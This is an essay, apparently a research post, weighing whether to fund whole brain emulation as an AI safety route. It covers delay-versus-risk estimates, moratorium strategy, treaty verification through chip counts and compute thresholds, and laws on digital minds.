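In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, estimates how much a year's delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential disaster unrelated to AI at about 0.1 percent. If a safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's delay has to lower the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay could easily do this.

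If a year is worth a full percentage point, losing one day costs

100 / 365 ≈ 0.27 basis points,

nine times what the grant achieves. If a year is worth only a tenth of a point, the lost day costs about 0.03 basis points and cancels the benefit almost exactly. These numbers are much too rough to prove that emulation research is harmful, but they do mean that a funder can't ignore spillover just because it is small.

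Without the spillover, a government could easily justify the grant. According to Jones, the values that governments already place on lives imply that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. By that standard, lowering the risk by 0.03 basis points for 340 million Americans is worth about $10 billion, a hundred times the cost of the grant. A funder should therefore worry about whether the research does good at all, and whether other projects do more, more than about the cost.

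Work on controlling engineered AI offers some such projects. Suppose spending $100 million on treaty verification raised the chance of a one-year slowdown by one in a thousand, and the slowdown lowered the risk by one percentage point. The expected reduction in risk would be 0.1 basis points, three times that of the emulation grant, with no obvious spillover. If the slowdown lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point, the expected reduction would be 0.01 basis points, less than that of the emulation grant even before subtracting the lost day. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but few people who think a treaty is possible would call it high.

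### Preparation and the value of early effort

The model doesn't apply to preparing for emulation. djbinder deliberately leaves out emulations' moral status and any longer-term role they might have, and a law on consent or ownership could be useful even if emulations did nothing for AI safety.

Shulman's online comment gives a reason to start this work early. A problem that people can see coming attracts those with the right skills but only a weak incentive to help. If there is little warning, only people who plan unusually far ahead will act, so their effort may achieve more. Shulman also observed that some work can't be rushed. Developing theories of safe AI might take decades, and so might building the political influence needed to regulate emulations.

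In 2026, Shulman's argument favours having a few specialists in emulation law. Engineered AI now gets attention from legislatures, newspapers and worried employees of AI companies, while emulation law gets almost none. If general AI shortened the remaining emulation research to a few years, there would be little time to find experts. But a subject can also be neglected because it is unlikely to matter soon, so the case for a large programme is much weaker.

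The cheapest useful project may be to study whether people should be working on emulation. 80,000 Hours knows of nobody who works on this question full time, and thinks attempts to answer it could be extremely valuable. Two researchers could spend a year on djbinder's guesses for less than $1 million.

80,000 Hours also says emulation research itself could be extremely valuable under two conditions: the funder is pessimistic about other forms of AI, and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. Many people meet the first condition, but without a moratorium, no plausible grant meets the second.

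### Emulation as a way out of a moratorium

Supporters of emulation can answer that if governments imposed a moratorium on AI and nobody found a better way to make it safe, the danger would return when the moratorium collapsed. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* describes the strategy favoured by leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as a global pause followed by "enhanced human labor", meaning people who think much better or faster than anyone does now.

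Emulation is one way to get such people. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo, the institute's chief executive, describes Soares's proposal that researchers abandon engineered general AI and pursue emulation or human enhancement instead. One argument for it is that regulators may struggle to tell when it has become safe to resume AI research, whereas it should be much clearer whether an emulation has succeeded. This seems too optimistic, since a damaged emulation might seem normal for a long time, but regulators could at least compare an emulation with the person it was meant to copy.

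Yudkowsky and Soares currently prefer enhancing human intelligence biologically. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares today's AI researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a promising theory from one that worked. They think people a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice their own mistakes reliably enough to design a safe superintelligence. They are unsure whether this would work and recommend exploring several routes that don't rely on AI.

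*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) defends human intelligence augmentation with a "reversal test". It argues that making people less intelligent would not make them safer, and that today's level is unlikely to be optimal, so making people more intelligent would probably help. This is a fair reason to reject the status quo as a default. But more intelligent people would also build dangerous AI faster, so the conclusion is much stronger while a moratorium holds.

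Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research at ordinary human speed. Emulations could at least be copied, and could run somewhat faster than people. But Carlsmith would rather use AI systems for the safety research, because they will probably be ready sooner than emulations, and because a moratorium of several decades would be very hard to maintain.

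Whether to fund emulation before a moratorium exists depends on how long the moratorium would last. One reader who replied to Malo argued that researchers should build the field now, so that trained people are available if a short or fragile moratorium begins. If the moratorium were permanent, there would be plenty of time to train them afterwards. Another reader thought emulation was decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away, so the effort should go into obtaining the moratorium.

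The second reader has the better argument about where most of the money should go, because emulation research can't take advantage of a moratorium until somebody obtains one. The first reader's argument still justifies spending a modest amount on training and equipment, provided the money supports work with little spillover, such as scanning methods and tests on worms and flies. If a moratorium came, governments could then expand the field from that base.

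### Work that serves both priorities

Some tasks are useful whichever technology comes first, and computer security is probably the best example. Defences that stop thieves from copying a person's scan can also stop them from stealing an AI model. Design control needs this protection too, because a company that waits 90 days before using a new model to build the next one gains little if a rival steals the model on the first day and uses it immediately.

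Displaced workers will need support even if governments slow AI down. In July 2026 the team behind the forecast *AI 2027* published a plan in which the United States and China make a verified deal and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in this scenario still roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

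Hanson's job insurance would be valuable in such a world, but the payout condition would matter. His example pays out when labour force participation falls below 10 percent, and official statistics count people looking for work as participants. If millions of unemployed people kept looking, the share of people with jobs could fall to 8 percent without triggering a payment. A contract based on the share of people in paid work would avoid this problem and pay out whether emulations or engineered AI had taken the jobs.

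A law on digital minds could also serve both purposes. Design control requires that authorities can stop any system quickly, while decent treatment may require them not to destroy a mind that has interests. A legislature could let officials pause any digital mind but require them to preserve its file. It would not have to decide first whether engineered systems are conscious, and it could give faithful copies of people further rights later.

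Treaty verification has the widest uses. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan from the *AI 2027* team calls for a "verified slowdown", in which progress that might otherwise take a year would take perhaps a decade. Inspectors who count chips to verify the slowdown would also find most emulation projects, since one emulation needs about 20,000 H100s.

They would then have to recognise what they had found, and current proposals are not well suited to this. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. By djbinder's central estimate, an emulation performs about 6 × 10^17 calculations per second, so it would pass that total in

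10^24 / (6 × 10^17) ≈ 1.7 million seconds,

or about 19 days. A lawyer could reply that the emulation is running and not training. But a brain learns whenever it is active, so the distinction that works for a language model does not work for a person.

One possible solution is a treaty that lets emulation laboratories have chips with their tensor cores permanently disabled. AI training relies on these circuits to multiply large tables of numbers quickly, but brain simulation cannot use them. The memo's figures imply that such a chip would run AI at roughly an eighth of the normal speed. The 20,000 chips for one emulation would still be as useful for AI as about 2,600 ordinary ones, so inspectors would have to keep watching, but a laboratory would gain much less by cheating.

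### Where the priorities conflict

Publishing AI research helps some kinds of control and undermines others. *Total research transparency would be nice* discusses the *AI 2027* team's proposal as an arms control deal, in which the two countries regulate advanced AI jointly so that neither has to fear the other is cutting corners. If all AI research were public, both countries could see which methods looked dangerous and agree to stop using them. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead stop AI research from being published, so that hidden groups could not use the methods.

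A funder can't fully satisfy both. A government can release a secret result later, but it can't take back a published one. It would therefore be sensible to show sensitive methods to foreign inspectors first and publish them only if that failed to create trust. Emulation laboratories could treat their models of how neurons learn the same way, and publish their safety tests and consent rules freely.

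Speeding up neuroscience is also hard to reconcile with slowing down AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon, but that emulation programmes deliberately pursue the results that would make such emulations possible. If this is right, more effective programmes are more dangerous. Supporters cannot remove this conflict by choosing better researchers, but they can reduce it by funding brain scans before research on the brain's learning rules.

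An emulation project during a moratorium would also need resources that the moratorium restricts. Carlsmith points out that the rules would have to leave it enough computing power and AI labour. A thousand emulated safety researchers would need half of the AI chips projected to exist worldwide at the end of 2026. A treaty that reduced the number of chips to make cheating harder would also reduce the number of emulations that could run.

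Using AI labour for emulation research gives governments a harder choice about when to halt AI development. If they halted it early, the existing AI would be relatively safe but might not help emulation researchers much, and the emulation project could outlast the moratorium. If they waited until AI could finish the project in a year, the kind of system the moratorium was meant to prevent would already exist. An AI that was excellent at neuroscience and poor at most other things might be a compromise, but nobody has shown that developers can build one that stays that narrow.

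Political attention is the scarcest resource, and linking emulation to a halt on AI could waste it. Some people who would support a halt strongly dislike uploading minds. One of Malo's readers wanted people to reject both AI and uploading and accept their biological limits. *If Anyone Builds It* advises people who disagree about human enhancement to cooperate on stopping AI first and argue later. Campaigners could follow this advice by leaving emulation out of their case for a moratorium and asking only that the law allow licensed emulation research.
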